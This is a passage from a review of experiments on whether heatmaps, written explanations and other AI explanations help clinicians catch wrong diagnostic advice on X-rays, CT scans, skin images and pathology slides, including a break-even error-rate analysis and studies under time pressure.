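Clinicians who saw the biased ratings did far worse than they had done alone, with or without heatmaps. The heatmaps appeared to recover 2.3 points of the loss, but the interval for that difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm, though the data are consistent with anything from a slightly larger loss to a recovery of more than half of it. The data do rule out a full recovery, because the group with heatmaps was 4.9 points below baseline even at the favourable end of its interval.

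With the standard model, the heatmaps were associated with an extra gain of 1.5 points, which could also be due to chance because the two intervals overlap widely.

The experiment does not show where the clinicians' check failed. Some may have ignored the map, and others may have looked at the coloured bones without knowing what to make of them. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it means. A doctor who thinks a heatmap marks disease will look for disease under the colour, find none in a collar bone, and perhaps conclude that the map was badly drawn. To catch the error, the doctor has to know that the colour marks what influenced the model, recognise that bone has nothing to do with pneumonia, and then discount the rating.

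An age detector relabelled as a pneumonia detector is also cruder than anything a hospital is likely to buy. A subtler fault would have been harder to see, so the experiment is a lenient test of the heatmaps, even though it is a harsh test of the AI.

### How often the AI can be wrong before it does harm

Half of the AI ratings in the experiment came from biased models, so the clinicians did worse on average with AI than without it. They lost 2.4 points with heatmaps (the average of +4.4 and −9.1) and 4.2 points without heatmaps. A hospital would hope for a much lower failure rate, and the same figures can be used to calculate how low it has to be.

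Let $g$ be the gain in accuracy when the model works normally, $l$ the loss when it fails, and $e$ the share of patients for whom it fails. The average change in accuracy is then $(1-e)\,g - e\,l$. Setting this to zero gives the break-even rate:

$$e^* = \frac{g}{g+l}$$

On these figures, AI with heatmaps would help clinicians on average as long as it failed for fewer than about 33% of patients (4.4 ÷ (4.4 + 9.1)), and AI without explanations would help as long as it failed for fewer than about 20% (2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3)).

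| | Gain $g$ | Loss $l$ | Break-even rate | Using the ends of the intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without heatmaps | 2.9 | 11.3 | 20% | 3% to 42% |
| With heatmaps | 4.4 | 9.1 | 33% | 13% to 58% |

The last column pairs the smallest gain with the largest loss, and the largest gain with the smallest loss. These pairings are extreme, but they show how uncertain the experiment leaves the answer.

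If the heatmaps' effect was real, it came mainly from making right advice more useful, and less from making wrong advice less harmful. If heatmaps had only raised the gain to 4.4 and left the loss at 11.3, the break-even rate would have risen from 20% to 28%. If they had only cut the loss to 9.1, it would have risen to 24%.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **What counts as a failure.** The standard model made some ordinary mistakes, and its gain of 4.4 points already includes the harm they did. The break-even rate therefore covers only additional failures like those of the biased models. If the standard model was wrong 20% of the time, to use an invented figure, and those errors were just as harmful, the total error rate at break-even with heatmaps would be 46% (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.326).
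- **Every biased rating misled.** If some of the biased models' ratings happened to be right, each wrong one did more damage than the average suggests, and the break-even rate is lower.
- **Trust stays the same.** Clinicians who saw the AI fail for every third patient would soon stop listening to it. If it failed once a month, they might check less carefully than the participants did, and each failure would cost more.
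- **All mistakes are equally serious.** If a mistake caused by wrong advice did twice as much harm as a mistake avoided through right advice, the break-even rate with heatmaps would fall from 33% to about 19%.

An average can also hide who benefits and who is harmed. A model that treats old age as a sign of pneumonia might fail for a small share of all patients, well under the break-even rate, but its errors would always affect the same group. Among patients over 80 without pneumonia, the error rate could be close to 100%.

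### Right advice that doctors rejected

Jabbour and colleagues' results suggest that the main danger is clinicians believing the AI too readily. A larger set of readings, on a different kind of scan, suggests that relying on AI too little does more harm. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (2024), Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues asked 125 readers from ten countries to look for intracranial haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull) on head CT scans. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the study in 2026.

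The readers in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) included 50 radiologists and 75 novices at the task, who were medical trainees and physicians from other specialties. Each read the same 50 cases in three separate sessions, in random order. The cases appeared once without AI, once with an AI prediction alone and once with a prediction and annotations on the scan. The AI advice was wrong in 20% of the cases, so a reader who always followed it would have made ten mistakes in a session.

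Yesil describes the annotations as overlays on the scan. They were most likely finding overlays, but the abstract does not specify how the researchers produced them or whether they were connected to what the model used. The results therefore do not show that an attribution map would have had the same effect.

Gaube and colleagues found that underreliance on correct advice harmed diagnostic performance more than overreliance on wrong advice did. Readers tended to reject correct advice when they were very uncertain. Annotations reduced underreliance and improved performance, particularly in difficult cases with bleeding.

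When the advice was right and came with annotations, the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times the odds without AI (confidence interval 1.49 to 2.28). Odds are the number of correct answers for every wrong one, so a reader who is right in 80% of cases has odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying by 1.84 gives 7.36 to 1, or 88%. This figure, sometimes quoted as the benefit of explainable AI, excludes the fifth of cases in which the advice was wrong. It also compares annotated advice with no AI, so part of the improvement comes from the prediction rather than the annotations.

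Comparing underreliance with overreliance also requires care, because right advice was four times as common as wrong advice. Readers could answer only "bleeding" or "no bleeding", so every mistake meant either disagreeing with right advice, which counted as underreliance, or agreeing with wrong advice, which counted as overreliance. In one session, a reader who ignored the AI completely and was wrong in 15% of all cases would make six mistakes in the 40 cases with right advice and one or two in the ten with wrong advice. Underreliance would seem to be the much bigger problem, even though the reader never used the advice.

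The finding is still real. Harm to patients depends on the total number of mistakes, and if a system in clinical use is right four times out of five, most avoidable mistakes will be in cases where the doctor could have followed its advice. But the result depends on that ratio, and we can infer little from it about how dangerous a single wrong output is.

Other evidence supports Gaube and colleagues. *Calibrating Reliance* reports simulations in which more than 300 medical professionals interpreted knee scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings and other material. AI advice raised their average accuracy by only two percentage points, and neglecting the advice was both more common and more damaging than misplaced trust. The participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, which may have made neglect more likely, because people who have just committed to an answer may be slower to give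 it up.

The annotations did not clearly speed up reading. When the advice was correct and annotated, readers took an estimated 1.81 seconds less per case than without AI, with an interval from 3.78 seconds less to 0.16 seconds more. Yesil suggests that checking the marked areas used up the time the annotations might have saved. If so, that is mildly encouraging, because it means the readers did look. But even a saving of 3.78 seconds would make no practical difference to a patient waiting for a diagnosis.

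### False alarms on head scans

Gaube and colleagues fixed the proportion of wrong advice in advance. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted reader evaluation in acute CT head interpretation (AI-REACT)*, Novak, Shah and colleagues (2026) instead used the output of a commercial product, qER, including any errors it made. The software lists the abnormalities it detects and highlights their location on the CT images with an overlay, or displays a message that it detected none.

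The study had thirty readers from four National Health Service trusts in the UK: 15 emergency clinicians, ten general radiologists and five radiographers, the staff trained to take the scans. They read 150 head CTs from emergency patients, first without AI and then, after a break of at least two weeks, with it. Specialists in brain imaging had found at least one critical abnormality, such as bleeding, a fracture or signs of a stroke, on 98 of the scans.

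With AI, the readers' sensitivity (the share of abnormal scans they recognised as abnormal) rose from 82.8% to 89.7%. Their specificity (the share of normal scans they recognised as normal) fell from 84.5% to 78.9%, a drop that was only just statistically significant. The study's main outcome, the readers' overall ability to tell abnormal scans from normal ones, did not change significantly. Novak and colleagues infer that the readers had mostly lowered their threshold for calling a scan abnormal. The overlay prompted them to look again at places they might have missed, but they could not dismiss enough of its false marks.

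About two thirds of the scans in the study were abnormal, which makes the trade-off between extra detections and extra false alarms look better than it would in most emergency departments. If only 100 of 1,000 scanned patients had a critical abnormality, then at the study's rates readers with AI would recognise about seven more of them and raise about 50 more false alarms among the other 900. That may still be worth it, because a missed bleed can kill and a radiologist can correct a false alarm later. But the readers did not filter out the software's errors as a human check is supposed to.

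At its default settings, the software wrongly reported signs of a stroke in about 30% of the scans that had none, and the readers' specificity for stroke fell significantly when they used it. The software detected only 58% of bleeds within the brain tissue and 65% of bleeds in the brain's fluid-filled cavities, and the readers became no better at detecting either, although they could see the original scan throughout.

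With AI, the emergency clinicians' sensitivity rose from 81% to 88%, about the level of the general radiologists without it. This gain is the strongest argument for such tools in a department with no radiologist at night, and a hospital could reasonably accept more false alarms in return. However, the study may overstate how well the software works. Its maker, Qure.ai, funded the work and employs some of the researchers. The study also excluded scans showing earlier brain surgery or metal, which are known to cause errors in the software's output.

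Average reading time fell from 192 seconds per scan without AI to 173 seconds with it. But every reader did the AI round last, so practice with the task and the viewing software may explain some or all of the difference.

### Ordering another scan

A physician who cannot tell by eye whether an overlay is right may be able to check it another way. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) studied one such check, ordering a chest CT. They recruited 231 doctors who worked in emergency departments in Türkiye, about half of them general practitioners, for an online survey with 20 chest X-rays. Ten of the patients had a pneumothorax, which was subtle in five of them.

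The doctors first said whether they thought the patient had a pneumothorax, with a third option for "not sure, I would order a CT". They then saw the same X-ray with the output of hChestXR, a commercial product. The software marked any pneumothorax it detected with a purple box, a label and a score, and otherwise left the image unmarked. The doctors then said whether they would order a CT.

The share of responses in favour of a CT rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. Among patients with a pneumothorax, it rose from 9.0% to 40.6%, and among those without one, from 7.1% to 12.8%. In the subtle cases, doctors initially answered "no pneumothorax" 339 times, and in 211 of these (62%) they chose a CT after seeing the box.

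The survey design probably exaggerated the increase. Doctors who first answered "yes, pneumothorax" were counted as not ordering a CT, even if they would have ordered one to confirm it. The second question had no option for doctors who decided to order a CT because of the AI. Perhaps as a result, 30.2% of the pairs of answers contradicted each other. When Cırıl and colleagues excluded those pairs, the increase shrank to 5.1 points (from 11.5% to 16.7%) and was no longer significant among patients without a pneumothorax. In the subtle cases the increase was still 18.6 points, so the box seems to have changed some decisions about the patients who most needed a second look.

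The researchers included no X-ray that the software got wrong, so the study shows how doctors respond to good advice but not whether they would have resisted a false box. If they had responded to a false box in the same way, the CT would have exposed the error, though it would have required some radiation, money and time. A CT is a much more reliable check than studying the overlay because it provides new evidence about the patient. But the man who became short of breath after a fall might be too unstable to go to the scanner, and then his physician would have to decide whether to insert a chest drain based on the X-ray, the examination and the box.

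The doctors chose more CTs in the survey after seeing the AI output, even though about 80% of them agreed that AI could reduce unnecessary chest CTs in emergency departments.

### Why the results differ

Jabbour's and Gaube's groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. If the AI fails for 20% of patients, as in the head CT experiment, then by Jabbour and colleagues' figures, clinicians with heatmaps would gain 3.5 points from the patients for whom it works (0.8 × 4.4) and lose 1.8 from the rest (0.2 × 9.1). They would be better off overall, even though each failure loses them about twice as much as each success gains. At that rate, helping doctors accept correct advice also does more good than helping them reject wrong advice, because there is four times as much correct advice. But the heatmap is supposed to protect the patients who receive wrong output, and the overall gain doesn't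 help them.

The kind of error matters too. In the respiratory failure experiment, the AI relied on a shortcut, and a clinician who recognised this from the coloured bones learned only that its rating was worthless. The clinician still had to make the diagnosis unaided, which participants did correctly 73% of the time. With a mark on a head CT, the reader has to decide whether the bright spot under it is blood, and the answer is most of the diagnosis. Fok and Weld's maze illustrates this kind of quick check, but the extra false alarms in AI-REACT show that readers often got it wrong.

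A well-placed mark can also make a wrong diagnosis more convincing. In a chest X-ray experiment described in Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, physicians who received wrong advice with highlighted areas of the image were correct only 23.6% of the time.

Expertise affects how much doctors gain from AI advice and how easily it misleads them. In an earlier experiment that used only correct advice, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, found that annotations helped physicians who were not radiologists. Emergency and internal medicine physicians improved significantly and radiologists only slightly, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*. Novak and colleagues also found no significant overall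 change in general radiologists' detection of critical abnormalities. Doctors who would miss a finding without an overlay gain the most from it, but they are also likely to have the most trouble recognising a false one. Cırıl and colleagues cite a mammography study in which wrong suggestions misled inexperienced readers most easily. The participants in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment were hospital generalists with a median age of 34, and radiologists might have learned more from the misplaced colours.

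None of the four research groups describes a time limit for decisions. The AI-REACT readers had four weeks for each round of 150 scans and spent about three minutes on each scan, roughly five times the 36 seconds that emergency consultants had per task in the observational study of their work. Even without a time limit on each scan, the readers failed to reject many of the software's false marks.

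## Experiments comparing heatmaps with text, examples and no explanation

When a doctor does better with an AI label and a heatmap than with no AI at all, the label alone may account for all of the improvement. To find out what the heatmap adds, researchers have to compare it with the label alone or with another form of explanation, such as a written rationale or a set of similar cases.

Most of these experiments took place outside acute care. Participants graded brain tumours, read mammograms and diagnosed rashes, usually with no time limit and never with a patient waiting, so their accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy in an emergency department. The differences between forms of explanation probably carry over better, because similar participants did the same task with each form. If a heatmap does not help an unhurried specialist catch errors, there is also little reason to expect it to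 help a hurried one.

### Adding a heatmap to a prediction

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons, 21 of them still in training, to read 25 brain MRI scans and distinguish glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, from lower-grade tumours of the same family. For each scan, the surgeons gave their own answer, saw the AI prediction and answered again, then saw an attribution map and answered a third time. The researchers had compared 16 attribution methods and used the one that most faithfully reflected the model.

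The surgeons' average accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the map as well. The last increase could easily be due to chance. The researchers' counts of individual answers also show what happened when the AI was wrong. (They pool all the answers, so their totals differ slightly from the averages per surgeon.)

| Surgeons' answer | Correct when the AI was right (670 readings) | Correct when the AI was wrong (89 readings) |
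|---|---|---|
| Alone | 576 (86.0%) | 50 (56.2%) |
| After the prediction | 612 (91.3%) | 42 (47.2%) |
| After the map | 616 (91.9%) | 43 (48.3%) |

After seeing the prediction, surgeons gave the same wrong answer as the AI in 47 readings. The map led them to correct three of these, but in two other readings it led them to switch from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. The map therefore did almost nothing to help surgeons catch the AI's errors. But the AI was wrong on only three of the 25 scans, so these figures depend heavily on those three patients and their maps.

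In 39 of the 47 shared errors, the surgeon had given the same wrong answer before seeing any AI output. To correct such an error, the doctor has to conclude from the heatmap that both they and the AI are wrong. Jin and colleagues asked surgeons before each heatmap whether they wanted to see it, and surgeons were more likely to say yes when the AI had disagreed with them. Two thirds of the surgeons wanted an explanation for fewer than 30% of the scans. If a hospital shows heatmaps only when doctors click a button, doctors will probably not open them in many of the cases where they and the AI are making the same mistake.

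The surgeons also rated how closely each map matched their clinical judgement, from 0 to 10. Among the four example maps that Jin and colleagues published, one for a wrong prediction scored 6.7 on average and one for a right prediction scored 3.1. They chose the four to illustrate the possible combinations, so the examples do not show how often a plausible map accompanies an error. The researchers think the maps did not help because a coloured region does not describe the clinical features in it or give a reason for the grade.

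In a mammography experiment, the explanations had no significant effect on radiologists' errors, although the AI's suggestions appeared to influence the radiologists strongly. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) recruited 92 radiologists, who each graded how suspicious both breasts looked in 15 examinations, making 2,760 decisions in total. The researchers deliberately made 27% of the suggestions wrong. Radiologists graded 78% of breasts correctly when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong.

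The comparison of explanations was smaller than the total of 2,760 decisions suggests. Only three of the seven groups of radiologists tested explanations: a suggestion alone, a suggestion with a heatmap, and a suggestion with a heatmap and a bar chart. The other four tested whether videos praising or criticising AI changed the radiologists' behaviour. If the groups were equal, each had about 13 people, too few to rule out a modest benefit. A senior radiologist also drew the heatmaps by hand over the area most likely to look diseased, so they were not attribution maps.

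The radiologists opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases that had one and kept it open for 13% of the reading time, or about 10 of an average 79 seconds. They usually opened it before looking at the AI's suggestion. They opened the bar charts for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases. If heatmaps fail as a safeguard, it is not always because doctors ignore them.

The best result for heatmaps comes from a study of chest X-rays. Senoner and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, randomly assigned radiologists to see an AI score either alone or with a heatmap. The radiologists had up to 35 minutes to check 50 X-rays for lung lesions, or at most 42 seconds each on average, and seven of the X-rays showed a lesion. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, report that the group with heatmaps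 was 4.7 percentage points more accurate. Experts with heatmaps were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

The task may explain part of the difference. A lung lesion is small and easy to overlook, so much of the task is finding it, and a mark can show where to look. In tumour grading, the surgeon can already see the tumour and has to decide what kind it is, which colouring it red does not show. Looking for a small pneumothorax is more like looking for a lesion. But the task cannot explain all of the difference. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) cites another study of lung nodules on chest X-rays in which location maps did not improve performance. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, the type of AI output made no significant difference to radiologists' assessments of nodules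 on CT scans.

A measure of the AI's certainty may be more useful than a heatmap. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, a study of suspicious breast findings, reports that a heatmap alone did not improve radiologists' accuracy, while a heatmap with a certainty level improved it by 2.8%. The radiologists found the heatmaps unintuitive because the colour lay mostly along the tumour's border, and they were used to studying the lesion itself. The AI's certainty most influenced whether they changed a diagnosis. This agrees with the computational tests at three hospitals, in which the model's confidence separated correct flags from incorrect ones better than the heatmap's position did.

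### Written explanations on chest X-rays

Kayser and colleagues compared text with heatmaps in conditions closer to acute care. Their 85 participants were medical students and doctors who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. The AI suggested one finding per image, such as pneumonia, fluid in the lungs or inhaled stomach contents. Each participant judged 80 X-rays: 20 with no explanation, 20 with a Grad-CAM heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. The AI's suggestions were right 70% of the time.

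The text explanations came from a model trained on radiology reports. The model first predicted a finding and then wrote an explanation based partly on that prediction. So when the prediction was wrong, it wrote an argument for the wrong finding in the style of a normal report.

An explanation can contain true statements about an image even when the diagnosis is wrong. For example, a text might correctly describe a shadow at the base of the right lung and wrongly attribute it to bleeding. To separate the two, three radiologists judged whether each suggestion was right and, on a scale of 1 to 7, how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. The researchers then chose cases that covered the whole scale, which gave four combinations:

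| AI suggestion | Explanation | Researchers' term | Example from the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Mostly incorrect | Revealing | Poor explanations of a supposed lung collapse helped participants notice the error |
| Right | Mostly incorrect | Confusing | Poor explanations made participants less accurate about inhaled material |
| Wrong | Mostly correct | Misleading | Good explanations persuaded participants of bleeding that was not there |
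| Right | Mostly correct | Convincing | Good explanations helped participants confirm pneumonia |

Accuracy did not differ significantly among the four kinds of support across all cases, but differences appeared when the researchers separated right suggestions from wrong ones. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants who had only text were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with only a heatmap and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. When the suggestion was wrong but the text was mostly correct, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than when they had no explanation.

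Text had the opposite effect when the AI's suggestion was right but the explanation was poor. Participants were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with a heatmap, because they tended to accept the suggestion despite the poor explanation. They agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when its suggestion came with text and 63.8% on average otherwise. Text made them more willing to follow the AI but didn't improve their judgment of when to follow it.

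Participants responded more to the quality of a heatmap. A poor heatmap made them doubt the suggestion, which helped when the suggestion was wrong and did harm when it was right. Heatmap and text together worked best when the quality of the explanation matched the correctness of the suggestion, with accuracy 6.3 points higher than without an explanation.

A doctor on a shift has no panel of radiologists to check whether the explanation and the suggestion match. The benefit depends on how often the two match, and in this experiment the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Another model could have a more favourable mix, especially since Kayser and colleagues selected their cases to include explanations of every quality. But the heatmaps computed at three hospitals concentrated on the chest to much the same extent whether the flag was right or wrong, so there is little reason to count on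 a better mix.

The participants liked text best and heatmaps least, ranking heatmaps slightly below no explanation on average. They also thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate. A hospital that asked its doctors which form they preferred would probably choose text, which led participants to accept the most wrong advice.

Participants also took longer when they had an explanation. They spent 36.0 seconds on an X-ray without one, 39.6 with a heatmap, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. A few extra seconds would rarely matter for one patient, but these participants only had to judge the X-ray.

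### Skin images, lay people and physicians

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested the same question on a larger scale. The final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. In one experiment, 623 people without medical training decided whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the AI classified ten of them correctly. Participants saw one of four displays: the prediction and its confidence, a Grad-CAM heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an older language model that can analyse images.

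The table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed when people saw the AI's advice. The last column shows the result of the break-even formula from the respiratory failure experiment.

| Display | AI right | AI wrong | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | 37% |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | 38% |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | 39% |
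| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | 39% |

Text helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. The heatmap had little effect in either case. The break-even rates are nearly identical because each form of explanation increased the gain and the loss in almost the same proportion. An explanation that helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones would have increased the gain more than the loss, but with these explanations people just followed the AI more.

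Because the AI was wrong only one time in six, people given text explanations still improved the most overall, by 7.7 points against 4.8 for those who saw only the prediction. A comparison of average accuracy alone would therefore favor text, although it did the most harm to people who received wrong advice.

The wrong explanations seldom contained invented details. In one case, the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and the language model justified the prediction by citing the mole's asymmetry, colour and border. Doctors use these features to recognise melanoma, but some harmless moles have them too. As in Kayser and colleagues' misleading cases, observations that were at least partly accurate supported a wrong conclusion.

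In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin diseases from photographs and could enter up to three possible diagnoses for each. Without AI, they put the correct disease first 11.5% of the time. With AI, this rose by 21.5 percentage points. The prediction without an explanation appeared to help most (25.8 points) and text least (17.7 points), but the difference could be due to chance. Wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy with any of the displays.

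Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protected the physicians. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu explains that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion.

The figures support a weaker conclusion. A group that is right 11.5% of the time could not have suffered the 21.1-point drop in accuracy that text explanations caused among lay people. The physicians also made limited use of good advice. The AI was right about 79% of the time, yet with its help they put the correct disease first in only about 33% of cases and among their three diagnoses in about 60%, so many seem to have listed the AI's suggestion below their own. Doctors who give little weight to any advice will resist wrong advice, but they will also rely too little on correct advice,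 which caused most of the harm in the head CT experiment by Gaube and colleagues.

To test the role of expertise, the researchers gave the same task to 320 medical students, who deferred to the AI more often than the physicians did. They counted participants as deferential if they misjudged every image that the AI misjudged, but on a task this hard, that can happen without any deference. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each of two such images would get both wrong about 78% of the time (0.885 × 0.885). Less knowledgeable students would therefore appear more deferential even if they relied on the AI no more than the physicians did.

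Text did clearly help physicians match their confidence to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with text, compared with 0.08 without AI. A doctor who knows when a diagnosis is shaky can order another test or call a colleague. But when physicians saw the AI's advice before giving their own answer, the share who were deferential rose most with text, by 19 points. Emergency physicians also see the advice first if an X-ray opens with the AI's label and heatmap already on it.

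Explanations that use dermatologists' own criteria may do better. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, such explanations raised 76 dermatologists' mean balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) from 79.9% with the AI's prediction alone to 82.7%. Individually, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

### Step-by-step reasoning and lists of alternatives

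Some forms of text explanation mislead more than others. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and a CT or MRI scan. One group worked without AI. The other groups received GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, as a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or as a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

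Radiologists given step-by-step reasoning were more accurate than those without AI (by 12.2 percentage points), those given the plain diagnosis (by 7.2 points) and those given the list (by 9.7 points). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise the model's errors.

However, the groups did not receive equally good advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases with step-by-step reasoning, 15 with the plain diagnosis and 13 with the list, counting only the list's first item. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 89.6% with the plain diagnosis and 95.8% with the list, and the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. But that analysis excludes the cases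 in which the format mattered most. In another analysis, which adjusted for whether the advice was right, radiologists still did better with step-by-step reasoning.

The results for wrong advice support the researchers' explanation less well. When both the diagnosis and the reasons were wrong, radiologists followed step-by-step reasoning 30.4% of the time and the plain diagnosis 30.6% of the time, so the reasoning did not make them noticeably better at rejecting errors. They followed the wrong first choice on a list of five diagnoses far more often, 80.0% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that naming five possibilities makes a list seem complete, so doctors stop looking for a diagnosis outside it. This is a concern for emergency medicine, where doctors routinely work from such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early.

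The radiologists had no time limit. The step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, which would take about 47 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. A busy emergency physician would have to skim them, and might take in the conclusion without checking the steps.

An AI can also show similar cases instead of a heatmap. Ud Din and colleagues found several studies in which explanations based on examples or medical concepts were associated with both better decisions and better opinions of the AI, but they call the evidence methodologically fragile. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with laypeople, similar images increased both the gain from right advice and the loss from wrong advice, though less than text did. Researchers have also designed displays of similar cases to slow readers down.

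### False reassurance and the case for imperfect explanations

Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that heatmaps give false reassurance about individual cases. As Hatherley and colleagues summarise it, part of the argument is that explaining an output is different from justifying it. Even a perfect account of how the model reached "pneumothorax" would not show that the patient has one. Other critics add that attribution methods only approximate the model's reasoning, and that a neat picture can discourage doctors from questioning the answer. On this view, a heatmap could be worse than no explanation, because it makes doctors feel that the output has been checked.

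Hatherley and colleagues argue that such explanations can be useful even though they are approximations. They point out that people rely on human experts' explanations, which often do not match how the experts reached their judgements. Scientists likewise learn from simplified models that are literally false. An imperfect explanation may still help a doctor predict how the AI will behave, and may help the two make better decisions together. Their main evidence for better decisions is the 4.7-point gain in Senoner and colleagues' experiment.

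On average, heatmaps hardly increased acceptance of wrong advice compared with showing only the prediction. If they falsely reassured doctors, the increase should have been larger. The neurosurgeons shared the AI's error in 47 readings before they saw the map and 46 afterwards. Lay people lost 15.3 points to wrong advice with a heatmap and 14.6 without one. In the respiratory failure experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians with heatmaps lost slightly less than those without. False reassurance is a much more accurate criticism of written explanations, at least for lay people and for clinicians who are not specialists in the task.

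However, the averages combine maps that alerted people with maps that misled them. Kayser and colleagues found both kinds. The misleading maps match the critics' description of a wrong suggestion with an explanation that looks right. They also support the critics' distinction between explanation and justification, since the information in those explanations was mostly correct but the conclusion was still wrong.

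The defence of explanations is only that they can improve joint decisions under some conditions, and one sound experiment is enough to establish that. This is less useful to a hospital, which has to know the conditions before it installs the software. Jin's and Rezazade Mehrizi's groups found no significant benefit from adding a heatmap, and Kayser and colleagues found none overall. Heatmaps may help with small lesions that are easy to overlook, but the evidence on lung nodules is mixed.

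The comparison with human experts is also limited because a physician who doubts a radiologist's explanation can telephone and ask what else the shadow might be, which is not possible with a heatmap. Hatherley and colleagues recommend giving doctors more than the explanation, including how reliable the system is, what data it was trained on and where it is known to fail. This information would help a doctor decide how much to trust the label "pneumothorax" in general, but not whether it is wrong for the man who became short of breath after a fall.

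The two sides partly address different questions. Hatherley and colleagues mainly ask whether doctors make better decisions across many patients, while Ghassemi and colleagues ask whether an explanation can show that the decision about a particular patient is right. A heatmap could raise average accuracy by helping doctors find lesions they would otherwise miss, yet give no warning when the AI is wrong. Senoner and colleagues' result is the most direct challenge to the critics because their experts also overruled more of the AI's errors. But those experts worked in a session devoted to one kind of finding, without the interruptions and competing patients of an emergency department.

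Heatmaps may be more useful before an emergency than during one. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input changed. Physicians who reviewed a few hundred old X-rays with their heatmaps might learn in advance when to discount the model's label.

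## Experiments that limit the time to decide

To find out how time pressure affects a doctor's use of AI, researchers have to compare judgements made with and without a time limit. The experiments on acute scans and on forms of explanation did not make this comparison, and Senoner and colleagues gave everyone the same time limit. The most detailed comparison with medical experts comes from pathology, where specialists examine tissue under a microscope.

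### Ten seconds to estimate a tumour

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image. Twenty-five were pathologists, and 15 of the 28 had more than 15 years' experience. Some genetic tests need a minimum percentage of tumour cells, such as 25% for direct DNA sequencing. If a pathologist wrongly puts a sample above the minimum, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

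The participants judged 20 images alone and, after a two-week break, the same images with AI. In each round, ten of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI, a working cell detector, was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. It displayed its own percentage and two example cells, one classed as tumour and one not. Participants could also switch on a simple finding overlay that marked every detected cell with a coloured dot.

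In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) set a ten-second countdown for each estimate. A standard model of mouse and keyboard use suggested that entering an estimate takes at least seven seconds, but people in a trial run found that too short. The researchers therefore chose ten seconds, the average time of the fastest person in that trial. The software blurred the image and the AI output after three quarters of the countdown. Participants could still enter an answer after the countdown ended, so the limit restricted viewing time more than thinking time.

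| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Weight of advice | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct first judgements reversed by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in the reversed cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |

AI made the participants more accurate overall. With it, they did slightly better under the countdown than they had done alone with no limit.

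The weight of advice is the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the AI's estimate that the person moves. It rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant but small increase. If a pathologist's first estimate was 20% and the AI's was 60%, the increase would move the pathologist's final estimate from about 39% to about 42%.

The researchers used a version of the measure that always lies between 0 and 1. With $I$ for the first estimate, $A$ for the AI's estimate and $F$ for the final answer, it is:

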